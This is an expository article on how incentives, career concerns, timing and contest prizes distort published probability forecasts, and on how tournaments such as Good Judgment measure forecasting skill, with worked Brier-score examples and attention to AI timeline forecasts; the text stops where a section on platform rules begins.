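# Separating forecasting skill from incentives and career effects, with special attention to AI timeline forecasters

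## Skill, information and incentives in a forecast

A published forecast reflects both what the forecaster believes and what they gain by saying it. The study of forecasting incentives tries to separate the two, because people who want to know when a recession will start, or when AI will match human experts at some job, need the forecaster's belief but see only the published number. Suppose that Ruth and Daniel each publish a 40% chance that a certain drug will win approval this year. Ruth believes 40%. Daniel believes 30%, but he sells a newsletter to investors who like bold predictions, so he gains by publishing a higher number. Because their forecasts are identical, they will receive the same accuracy score whatever the regulator decides.

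A simple model keeps the parts separate:

report = belief + shading

Shading is the gap between what forecasters report and what they believe, when the gap exists because they benefit from it. Ruth's shading is zero and Daniel's is ten percentage points. Economists use the term "career concerns" when the benefit is future jobs, salary or reputation. What forecasters believe depends on their skill, which is the lasting ability to turn given information into accurate probabilities, and on their private information, which is relevant facts that other forecasters lack.

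Skill and private information are hard to tell apart even in theory. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012) describe a forecaster who starts from a public expectation μ and receives a private signal s. The public expectation has precision ν and the signal has precision τ, where precision is one divided by the variance. The honest forecast is the average weighted by precision, (νμ + τs)/(ν + τ). If the public expectation is 2% growth, the private signal is 4% and both are equally precise, the honest forecast is 3%. A high τ may come from private information, such as a tip from a friend at the finance ministry, or from skill at reading published statistics. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen themselves note that a private signal can come from the forecaster's own model for interpreting public news.

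### Scores that reward honesty

The formula used to grade a probability forecast creates its own incentive. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let q be the reported probability. The Brier score is (y − q)², averaged over questions, and lower is better. A report of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it does not, and higher is better. The two scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who reports 0% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

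Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Some natural alternatives are improper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a weather forecaster an amount equal to the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, she earns 0.54 on average by reporting those beliefs and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, note that a score based on the absolute difference between y and q is also improper.

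For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. A forecaster with belief p who reports q expects to score (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. So

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best only by honestly reporting p. The expected logarithmic score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, where the expected score peaks.

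The same algebra shows why nobody should compare Brier scores across different sets of questions. If p is the actual chance of an event, even a forecaster who knows p exactly cannot get below p(1 − p) on average. Someone who knows the odds of fifty coin tosses expects a score of 0.25. Someone who says 10% for each of fifty events whose real chance is 5% expects a better score, 0.05, despite being out by a factor of two. When two forecasters answer the same questions, p(1 − p) appears in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Lai and colleagues use this cancellation to estimate, from the difference between two average scores, which forecaster came closer to the actual probabilities, even though nobody observes those probabilities.

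Comparing forecasters' skill also requires forecasts made on the same date. Someone who says in January that a company has a 20% chance of going bankrupt by New Year gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it survives. Someone who waits until mid-December and says 2% gets a better score, 0.0004, because they have seen eleven more months of news.

### Rewards outside the score

The proof assumes that the expert maximises expected utility, an assumption that *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) spells out for scoring rules in general. It also assumes that the expert has no stake in the forecast except the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls the second assumption "patently false" for many real uses of forecasts.

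Suppose that Daniel's newsletter brings him a reward of b times q, measured in the same units as the Brier score, so that a higher number earns him more whatever happens. He now wants to minimise

(q − p)² + p(1 − p) − bq

Setting the slope 2(q − p) − b to zero gives q = p + b/2 (or 1, if that is lower). With p = 0.3 and b = 0.2, he reports 0.4, which raises his expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22. If a full Brier point costs him $1,000, then b = 0.2 is worth $2 per extra percentage point in his forecast. Going from 30% to 40% earns him $20 and adds $10 to his expected Brier penalty.

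A ten-point distortion therefore worsens the expected score by only 0.01, and it takes a great many questions to distinguish a gap of this size from luck. Whenever the event happens, which Daniel expects three times in ten, he scores better than he would have with an honest forecast (0.36 against 0.49). Smaller distortions are even harder to detect. Shading a forecast by b/2 worsens the expected score by b²/4, so a five-point distortion has a quarter of the effect of a ten-point one. The logarithmic score is little better at revealing the distortion. With natural logarithms, Daniel's expected loss rises from 0.611 to 0.632.

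Financial economists described this structure before the designers of forecasting platforms did. In *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, Lim (2001) models stock analysts who want both small squared errors and access to the managers of the companies they cover, and who get more access by being optimistic. The forecast that best serves them is therefore too high, by an amount that varies predictably with the analyst and the company. Lim finds that actual forecasts are consistent with this.

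For simplicity, the example makes Daniel's shading b/2 whatever he knows. Marinovic and colleagues extend their model to partisan forecasters and find that bias grows with the reward for it and with the forecaster's own precision, and shrinks as public information improves. If they are right, the best-informed people in a field may also shade the most, and subtracting the same amount from everyone's forecast won't correct a whole panel. They also cite contrary evidence from Fang and Yasuda, who found that analysts with a personal reputation to protect resisted conflicts of interest better.

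A forecaster's outside interest also need not rise smoothly with the reported number. In Boutilier's example, a mayor will move a ceremony indoors if the chance of rain exceeds some threshold, say 35%, and the weather forecaster's relative owns the banquet hall. A forecaster who believes 30% needs only to report 36%, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0036, and one who believes 60% can report it honestly. Misreporting is therefore concentrated among forecasters whose beliefs fall just below the threshold. Boutilier's remedy is a payment that cancels the expert's interest, so that payment and interest together behave like a proper score. In Daniel's case it would mean deducting 0.2q from his pay. To set the payment, however, the mayor has to know how much the forecaster cares about the banquet hall. If she knows this only roughly, she can limit misreporting but not rule it out. Hardly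 anyone knows b for a public forecaster with a newsletter, a consultancy or hopes of a job.

Wanting to look well informed is enough to make a forecaster shade her forecast, even if she has no preference for high or low numbers. In the earlier growth example, the public expectation is 2%, the forecaster's signal is 4% and her honest forecast is 3%. An audience that expects honesty will infer from a forecast of 3% that her signal was 4%. She expects growth of 3%, so she expects the audience to find that her signal was one point off. If she reports 2.5% instead, the audience infers a signal of 3%, which is her best guess of the truth, and she appears better informed than she is. Marinovic and colleagues show that this pulls forecasts towards the consensus for as long as the audience believes they are honest. An audience that recognises the shading learns less from every forecast.

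Timing can break a proper score too, and here the problem bears directly on forecasts of technology. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider questions that can resolve early only if the event happens. "Will a company achieve X by 2035?" can come out yes next month but cannot come out no until 2035. A forecaster who prefers credit soon to credit later gives extra weight to the outcomes in which the event comes early, and a proper score that carries more weight for some outcomes than for others is no longer proper. Let p be the believed chance of the event, e the part of p that falls early, and r the extra value of an early payoff. The best report under the Brier score is

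q = (p + er)/(1 + er)

With p = 0.3, e = 0.2 and r = 0.25, it comes to one third. The effect on whole distributions over dates is larger than it may sound. Someone who thinks a milestone is equally likely at any moment in the next ten years has a median of five years. If that person discounts future credit at 10% a year, the report that maximises the discounted reward has a median of about 3.8 years. The same incentive exists without formal scoring, because a public intellectual who names an early date can be proved right long before anyone could prove them wrong.

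### Calibration

Checking a forecaster's calibration may reveal shading that the total score hides. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance occur. If Daniel is otherwise calibrated but adds ten points to every forecast, the events he gives 40% will happen about 30% of the time, and a reader with enough of those forecasts can detect the difference.

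If drugs like this one win approval 30% of the time, Ruth's sincere 40% is a mistake, and her record will look exactly like Daniel's. Calibration measures the sum of mistaken belief and shading, so the two can cancel. A forecaster who sincerely underrates every event by ten points and then shades upwards by ten is perfectly calibrated. Good calibration also doesn't prove knowledge. As Marinovic and colleagues note, someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated without knowing anything about tomorrow.

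Hoga and Lehmann used calibration to look for shading on Metaculus, an online platform where forecasters earn reputation points under a logarithmic score as soon as a question resolves. They compared 775 questions with a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election, with 798 that could resolve early only if the event happened, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge to Crimea before 2024. They measured the difference within the record of each of 202 forecasters, so that it could not come from different people choosing different questions, and reweighted the forecasts to balance the topics between the two groups. For events that happen 30% of the time, the average forecaster reported 32.9% on fixed-date questions and 36.4% on the others. For events that happen 70% of the time, the figures were about 70% and 79%. As in Daniel's case,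 the distortion was visible but reduced accuracy only slightly. Poor calibration added 0.0023 to the Brier score on fixed-date questions and roughly 0.011 on the others.

It is less certain that the gap comes from shading. Hoga and Lehmann point to a limited set of questions that ask whether something will *not* happen, where forecasts came out too low. They argue that a cognitive bias would be unlikely to reverse with the wording. But a sincere belief that change comes sooner than it does would also reverse, because anyone who overestimates the chance of an event underestimates the chance that it won't happen. By their formula, a forecaster would have to value points from a "yes" about 17% more than points from a "no" to move from 32.9% to 36.4%, and roughly 60% more to move from 70% to 79%. The median forecast looked only 118 days ahead, and few people are that impatient for points on a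 website, so some of the gap is probably honest error.

Other research separates bias from other components of accuracy. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of analysts' earnings estimates, finds that much of the difference between analysts is individual bias. It does not count a lack of bias as expertise, because anyone who sees a steady bias can correct for it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) splits the Brier scores of language models into bias, information and random noise. Models trained with different scoring rules as their reward improved by similar amounts, but through different mixtures of the three. Correcting for a bias works only while the bias is stable, however, and the bias changes when the forecaster's incentives change.

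### What a change of incentive changes

Without the newsletter, Daniel's forecast falls to 30% while Ruth's stays at 40%, so changing the payoff distinguishes two records that no score could tell apart. Every design that follows the same person from one set of incentives to another relies on this kind of difference. Such a design would isolate shading if incentives affected nothing else, but they also affect how hard people work, which questions they answer and when they speak. Boutilier already asks that a scoring rule encourage sincere reports, effort and participation.

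Effort changes what a forecaster believes. A forecaster with money at stake reads more and revises more often, so her scores improve even if her ability and honesty stay the same. On a platform that scores forecasts every day, someone who updates daily will beat an equally able person who updates monthly. An observer who ignores effort will mistake the better scores for greater skill or for the end of an earlier distortion in the forecasts.

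A forecaster's choice of questions can bias their record even if every forecast is honest. Metaculus lets people choose which questions to answer, which is why Hoga and Lehmann compared each person's forecasts with that same person's other forecasts. That comparison can still be biased if a person's choice of questions changes with the incentive. For example, if an analyst stops covering companies she expects to do badly, her published forecasts will be more optimistic on average than before, even though they are all sincere.

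The choice of when to speak raises much the same problem. Suppose a researcher privately revises her estimate every month but mentions it in public only when it has moved in the direction her audience likes. Each number she gives is what she believes that day, but the series is still misleading. The remedies for shading don't help, because her reports match her beliefs.

A new job can set off all four effects, and it usually brings new information too. Ke and Yu (2006) hypothesize that stock analysts bias their forecasts to please a company's managers, who reward them with private information that makes their forecasts more accurate than their rivals'. If so, greater accuracy would be a sign of bias rather than honesty. A researcher who joins a company that builds frontier AI models may see unreleased test results and receive shares in the company in the same week. If her forecast for advanced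 AI then moves five years closer, that shift is the change in her belief plus the change in her shading. Comparing her with similar forecasters who didn't change jobs removes the effect of news that reached everyone, but it doesn't separate the effect of what she learned inside the company from the effect of what she gained by joining it.

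## Measuring skill under equal incentives in the Good Judgment tournaments

When forecasters all face the same payoffs, differences in payoffs cannot explain why some are more accurate than others. A series of tournaments that began in 2011 came close to this condition. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) calls such contests "level-playing-field competitions". The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five academic teams recruit forecasters and ask them the kinds of geopolitical and economic questions that the agencies asked their own analysts, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. By 2015, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016), more than 25,000 people had made well over a million predictions. The Good Judgment Project won. The psychologists Philip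 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had launched it to find out whether some people are naturally better at prediction and whether anyone can improve.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes the project's first two years. Forecasters gave probabilities on 199 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average, and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. They all had the same goal, a low average Brier score. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions in a year received $150 after the first year or $250 after the second, regardless of accuracy. Hardly any of their careers can have depended on whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. A leaderboard showed the best 10% in each group, and rewards for rank can tempt people to exaggerate, but everyone in a group faced the same temptation.

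The project also randomly assigned people to different conditions, so the groups began with about the same average ability and any later gap between them came from the conditions. Some people received 45 minutes of probability training and others received none. Some worked alone and others joined online teams that shared news and arguments. After the first year, the project took the top 2% (60 people), called them superforecasters and put them into five teams of twelve.

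The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for forecasts made at different stages while a question was open. The project adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double what the method in Ruth and Daniel's example would give.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
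| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, the superforecasters' average score was 0.20 better than that of untrained people working alone. Ordinary forecasters with training and a team did 0.11 better than the untrained people, and because training and teams were assigned largely at random, that improvement is mostly due to them. The remaining 0.09 reflects both the superforecasters' talent and any benefit from working in elite teams. These are raw averages over questions that people chose for themselves, but the superforecasters kept a wide lead when Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores within each question.

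### Stable accuracy and regression to the mean

One accurate year may be luck, so researchers usually check whether the same people are accurate again. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, did this with data from IARPA's second tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which ran in 2018 and 2019. They divided each season's questions into an earlier and a later half. Among 326 volunteers in 2018, the correlation between a person's accuracy in the two halves was 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the accuracy measure. Among 547 paid workers in 2019, it was 0.54 to 0.66. The paid workers also answered more questions each (55 on average, against 14), which reduces the effect of luck on their scores, so the higher correlation is not evidence that pay made anyone more consistent.

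If r is the correlation between scores in the two halves of a season, a standard correction for test length, 2r/(1 + r), gives the share of the variation in full-season scores that is stable. That share is 53% for the lowest of these correlations and 80% for the highest. It includes the effects of steady effort as well as skill, because each makes a person more accurate in both halves.

Past accuracy predicted future accuracy less well when the researchers tested it on new questions they had set aside. Predictions built on the first 60 questions of 2018 and tuned on the next 64 had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.41 with accuracy on the last 64, which means they explained 8% to 17% of the variation. Himmelstein and colleagues report models that explain 57% of the variation in 2018 and 53% in 2019, but these models use intelligence tests, demographics and activity as well as past accuracy, and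 the percentages cover only lasting differences between people, not all the variation in their scores. When fewer than 40 questions had resolved in 2018, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted future accuracy better than past accuracy did.

Any correlation below one implies regression to the mean. People who score z standard deviations above average in one period should score about rz above average in the next, where r is the correlation between scores in the two periods. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of people average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If nothing else in their situation changes, they should fall to about 0.9 with r = 0.36, or about 1.3 with r = 0.54.

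Mellers and colleagues found "no evidence" that superforecasters regressed to the mean in the second year, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they avoided regression two years in a row. Some luck must still have helped them finish in the top 2% over 85 questions in the first year, because success from skill alone would require a correlation of one. Their scores should have dropped when that luck did not repeat. The move to elite teams probably raised their scores by about as much as the loss of luck lowered them.

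They gained a title to live up to, training in probability and eleven very able teammates who shared what they found, all at once. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question and answering 95 questions, compared with 1.6 and 61 on regular teams. The scoring rewards updating because the project scores a forecast every day and carries the last one forward until the forecaster changes it. If a question resolves yes after 30 days, someone who says 60% throughout scores 0.32, and someone who moves to 85% halfway through scores 0.18.

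*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) isolates the effect of promotion by comparing people who barely earned an invitation to an elite team with people who barely missed one. The two groups had nearly the same record, and luck had contributed about equally to both, so regression to the mean should have lowered their later accuracy equally. The invitation raised accuracy the next year by 0.265 standard deviations of the scores on a question (standard error 0.035). This estimate includes people who declined the invitation, so it probably understates the effect of joining a team on those who joined.

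The comparison covers only people who answered at least 30 questions in the second year, and an invitation may itself have affected who stayed that active. It measures the effect on people near the cutoff, who may have gained more from strong teammates than the very best forecasters did. It also doesn't separate the effect of teammates from the effects of the title, the training and the extra work. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that researchers can even distinguish between two of the possible causes in this setting, more information and better analysis.

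Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed the project's findings. If keeping the status meant finishing in the top 2% again, stable skill alone would produce a much lower share. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.66, the highest that Himmelstein and colleagues found, a little over 25% would repeat. With a correlation of 0.36, about 10% would, and with pure luck, 2%. A share of 70% would require a correlation of about 0.95, or help from the elite teams.

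The project could have separated talent from the effects of promotion by promoting a random half of its best forecasters and leaving the others where they were. Without that experiment, the evidence supports the conclusion of Mellers's 2015 article that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", but doesn't show how much each part contributes. *Superforecasters* (2021), a white paper by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, reports an average daily error of 0.166 for superforecasters and 0.259 for users of the company's open website. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison also doesn't isolate talent, because it sets a selected group against a public website where anyone can forecast, and talent, effort and setting all contribute to the difference.

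### Item response models

Because forecasters choose which questions to answer and when, a plain average of scores favours people who answer easy questions late. Standardising scores within each question removes the advantage of choosing easy questions but not of answering late. Item response models, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests, estimate each person's ability and each question's properties together.

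Himmelstein and colleagues begin by converting each Brier score to an accuracy between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question this is simply the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. They then stretch the scale with the inverse of the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. To these stretched accuracies they fit the equation

accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ + error

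Here t is the time left until the question resolves. An average forecaster's expected accuracy is b₀ long before that date and b₁ on the date itself, and b₂ sets how fast it changes from b₀ to b₁. The forecaster's ability is θ, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across forecasters. The parameter λ measures how strongly accuracy on this question depends on ability.

Suppose an average forecaster on a certain date gives 69% to the outcome that later happens, which is 0.5 on the stretched scale. The model predicts that a forecaster with ability one standard deviation higher would reach 1.0 (84%) if λ is 0.5, but only 0.6 (73%) if λ is 0.1. A good forecast on the question with the higher λ is therefore stronger evidence of ability and counts for more in the estimate of θ. The model can be used to distinguish a hard question from a weak set of forecasters because the people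 who answered it also answered other questions, where their results can be compared with everyone else's.

In the 2018 test on new questions, the item response estimate had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for simple averaging. A simpler regression that adjusts for the question and the forecast date reached 0.36, which was not significantly worse than the item response estimate. Most of the gain over simple averaging therefore comes from adjusting for when people forecast.

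A drawback of stretching the scale is that the average of the stretched accuracies is not a proper score. A forecaster who believes p and reports q has an expected score of (2p − 1) times the stretched value of q. For someone who believes 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.51 for a report of 90%. The tournament graded people on Brier scores, so they had no reason to exaggerate to raise this average, but the model can still overestimate the skill of a naturally overconfident forecaster.

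Other choices of score also change who looks skilled. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, rescored 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions from the four-year tournament. Their rules penalise errors more heavily the later they come, because forecasting gets easier as news arrives. Forecasters' relative standing changed, and the training and teamwork that Mellers and colleagues had found useful may not have improved foresight measured this way. Schuler and colleagues recommend one of these rules as the default, partly because it gives superforecasters better scores than the alternatives do, which makes it a poor choice for testing whether superforecasters are better.

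### Bias, information and noise

A single ability score does not show why one forecaster beats another. To find out why, Satopää and colleagues (2021) fitted a model of bias, information and noise to the Good Judgment forecasts. In the model, an event happens when a hidden quantity ends up above zero. Each forecaster forms a reading of that quantity from the evidence and converts the reading into a probability. Bias is the average gap between the reading and the hidden quantity. Information is the covariance between the two, or how far they move together. Noise is the remaining variance in the reading, which is unrelated to the outcome.

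The Brier score alone cannot separate bias from noise. If the evidence supports 30%, a forecaster who always says 40% scores 0.01 worse on average than one who says 30%, and so does a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 20% and 40%. The difference becomes visible over many questions, because only the first forecaster's probabilities are too high on average. It also matters when pooling forecasts, because averaging ten forecasters removes most of the error from independent noise but none of the error from a shared bias.

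Satopää and colleagues estimate that training, teamwork and promotion to elite teams all helped reduce noise. The training result is a little surprising, because the training was designed to reduce cognitive biases. The findings also suggest that much of a good forecaster's apparent advantage in knowledge may be greater consistency in using information everyone has.

This model would count Daniel's extra ten points as bias. Like calibration, it can't distinguish them from a sincere mistake, although most of the bias among tournament forecasters with no stake in the answers is presumably sincere. The model does distinguish a steady distortion from a lack of information.

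### How many questions it takes

Whichever model they use, researchers need enough questions. Let d be the true difference between two forecasters' average Brier scores on the same questions, and s the standard deviation of the difference from one question to the next. After n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of s/√n. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, d must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

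n ≈ (2.8 × s/d)²

For example, two forecasters who always differ by 15 percentage points on events with an even chance would produce a spread of s = 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. With that spread, detecting a difference of d = 0.05 takes about 71 questions. The gap between superforecasters and trained teams in the middle of a question's life is close to this size (0.09 on the doubled scale), so one year of the tournament, with about 100 questions, could be enough to detect it. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 441 questions, nearly as many as the tournament had in four years.

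Daniel's shading worsens his average score by 0.01. If a researcher could somehow compare his published forecasts with his honest ones, s would be about 0.09 and the comparison would take some 660 questions. A calibration check would usually need fewer than 200 of his 40% forecasts to show that those events happen only 30% of the time, but it wouldn't show whether he knew that.

These numbers apply to two people chosen in advance. Among 1,000 forecasters of identical ability, about 25 will beat the average by a "significant" margin through luck, so identifying the best requires a second set of questions. Five questions about one war also provide less evidence than five unrelated questions, because they depend on the same news. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) recommends that organisers who have the resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask at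 least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and select the top 2%. Someone who publishes one date a year for the arrival of advanced AI will never produce enough resolved forecasts to be assessed this way.

### Testing skill without waiting for outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, has tried to shorten the wait with a Forecasting Proficiency Test. The test combines forecasting questions with cognitive tasks such as continuing a number series, updating a probability on new evidence, and recognising that 1 in 10 is a better chance than 9 in 100. The developers report that the whole test predicts more than 60% of the variation in forecasting performance in other settings, and that the cognitive tasks alone, which require no waiting, predict about 40%. The test is better at identifying poor forecasters than at distinguishing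 the best from the good.

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, shortened the cognitive part with an item response model that treats each task as a single exam question. After each task, the model updates its estimate of the person's ability and selects the task most informative about someone at that level. They developed it on 170 people and tested it on a second sample of more than 1,000, where performance on the selected tasks was still closely related to forecasting accuracy.

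A neutral test helps separate skill from incentives because nobody gains by slanting an answer about a series of numbers. If a researcher does well on it and later publishes badly biased forecasts about her own industry, the bias is probably not due to a lack of general ability. It may be due to her interests or to gaps in her knowledge of the subject.

Proxy scoring gives a quick result even for questions that will take decades. In the usual version, Atanasov and Himmelstein explain, each forecast's score is its squared distance from the crowd's average forecast. If p is the actual chance, q the individual's report and c the crowd's forecast, the proxy score is

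(q − c)² = (q − p)² − 2(q − p)(c − p) + (c − p)²

The first term is what distinguishes forecasters in the ordinary Brier score, and the last is the same for everyone who answers the question. If an individual's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, the middle term averages out over many questions, and proxy scores then rank people almost as well as real outcomes do.

When the crowd is wrong and many of its members share the error, the middle term rewards them for it. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the crowd says 20%. A forecaster who says 60% gets a proxy score of 0.16, and one who says 20% gets a perfect 0. Their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40, so the proxy score ranks the worse forecaster first. Paying people by proxy score would make this worse, because their best strategy would be to report their guess of the crowd's number. The method is therefore least reliable for questions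 about the far future, where the crowd has no record and the method is most needed.

### Does the skill carry over to other subjects?

The tournaments covered many countries and topics, from elections to the price of gold, and the superforecasters kept their lead across them. Subject knowledge also seems to have mattered little. In the 2018 season, scores on a world affairs quiz correlated at only about 0.1 with forecasting accuracy, half the correlation for intelligence tests. In 2019, the correlation was 0.30 for the number-series task and about 0.1 for a shorter quiz. Both quizzes were unreliable, however, which lowers any correlation with them. Atanasov and Himmelstein rank past accuracy as the strongest of five kinds of evidence about forecasting skill and measures of expertise, such as education and publications, as the weakest.

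All this favours the view that the skill is general, as do the questions in the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which cover economics, politics and popular entertainment. But these are mostly subjects on which an intelligent newspaper reader can learn what is relevant in an afternoon. The evidence that the skill extends to technical subjects is weaker. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, an online review of the evidence, notes that in CSET Foretell, a tournament on technology and security policy, another team's relative Brier score was four times better than the "top forecasters" team's. One team's result in one tournament is weak evidence, but technology and security policy is much closer to AI than the Greek debt crisis is.

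The time horizon may matter more than the subject. The project's forecasters worked on questions that lasted about three months and learned their scores soon afterwards. Frequent updating was one of the superforecasters' strengths, but it does not explain their whole lead, because they were already ahead in the first week of a question (0.25 against 0.40 for trained teams). Even then, the outcome was usually only months away, and they could often start from a count of similar cases. On a question about clashes in the China seas, the best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the rate of such clashes in past four-month periods. No such count exists for machines that match human experts, so the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panels are a better guide to superforecasters' skill on that subject than their record in geopolitics.

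## Contest prizes and rankings that reward misreporting

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty when forecasters receive rewards proportional to their scores. Most contests reward only the best score, so honest reporting can reduce a forecaster's chance of winning. Suppose Ruth and nine other forecasters all believe an event has a 60% chance, and one prize goes to the best Brier score on that single question. If they all report 60%, they tie and Ruth has a 10% chance of winning. If she reports 100% while the others report 60%, she wins if the event happens, so her chance rises to 60%. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40, but the prize depends only on who scores best.

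The other nine can work this out too. If all ten report 100%, each is back to one chance in ten, and anyone who switches to 0% will win alone the four times in ten that the event doesn't happen. In one stable outcome, six report 100% and four report 0%. Each then has one chance in ten, and anyone who changed their report would have a lower chance of winning. The average of the ten reports is still 60%, but no report matches its author's belief, and the winner is no better a forecaster than the others.

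Exaggerating can also improve a forecaster's chance of winning when beliefs differ. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she gives herself a 20% chance of winning. Reporting anything above 90% would raise that to 80%.

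Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival. Such forecasters should typically push their reports towards 0% or 100%, so people with well-calibrated beliefs will look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a reader who knows about the competition can correct for this, but the reader needs some idea of how much each forecaster cares about winning. The correction fails in the ten-forecaster example, where a report of 100% could come from almost any belief.

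A similar strategy won a real contest in 2017. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, asked entrants for the probability of each result in the US college basketball championship. Witkowski and colleagues recount that the winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

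Adding questions weakens the incentive to misreport, because a forecaster who gambles on every question will usually lose some of the gambles. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true odds faced 30 less accurate rivals. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she was honest and 17.3% if she distorted two forecasts. The 17.3% figure is the best of many simulated distortions, so luck probably inflates it a little. With about ten questions, distorting a single forecast gained her much less.

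In another of their simulations, with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 forecasters, highly skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached the top five less often than unskilled forecasters did. The most successful group was skilled forecasters who took their answer closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Because there are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many ways the questions can turn out, some dishonest report must win in exactly the same cases as the honest one.

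Their solution is to draw the winner by lottery. Let S be one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. On a single question with n forecasters,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own S − average S of the others)

Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with their score relative to the others' scores. These gains and losses cancel, so the chances always add up to one. Ruth's report affects only her own S in the formula, and she gets the best expected S by reporting her true belief. If she believes 60% but reports 100% while the other nine report 60%, her chance of winning is 11.6% if the event happens and 3.6% if it doesn't. By her own 60% estimate, that averages 8.4%, compared with 10% if she reports honestly.

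The method adapts an earlier scheme from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), which pays each forecaster the difference between her score and the average of the others' scores. The scheme has to subtract, because if the organiser divided each score by the total instead, the value of a better score would depend on how the others did, and forecasters would shift their reports towards the outcome in which a better score was worth more to them. In one example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster who believes the probability is 50% faces a rival who reports 100%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and the forecaster is certain to win with any report below 100%, so a better score helps her only if the event does happen. Her chance of winning is 71% if she reports honestly and 74% if she reports 80%.

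The lottery's disadvantage is noise. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of ten wins at most one time in five. In the same field, a forecaster whose expected Brier score is 0.05 better than the others' average, roughly the superforecasters' lead over trained teams, has a 10.5% chance instead of 10%.

For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent and forecasters treat them that way, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as questions are added, but slowly. When two forecasters' expected scores differ by 0.05, the better one needs about 1,080 questions to have a 95% chance of winning. If both would report honestly anyway, comparing their average scores would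 take only about 25 questions, assuming the spread of 0.15 used earlier.

A lottery also changes only the incentive created by the prize. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people will still exaggerate to get a high rank if the reputation it brings is worth more than the prize. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, which would remove much of what attracts people to a contest.

### Flawed rules on forecasting platforms

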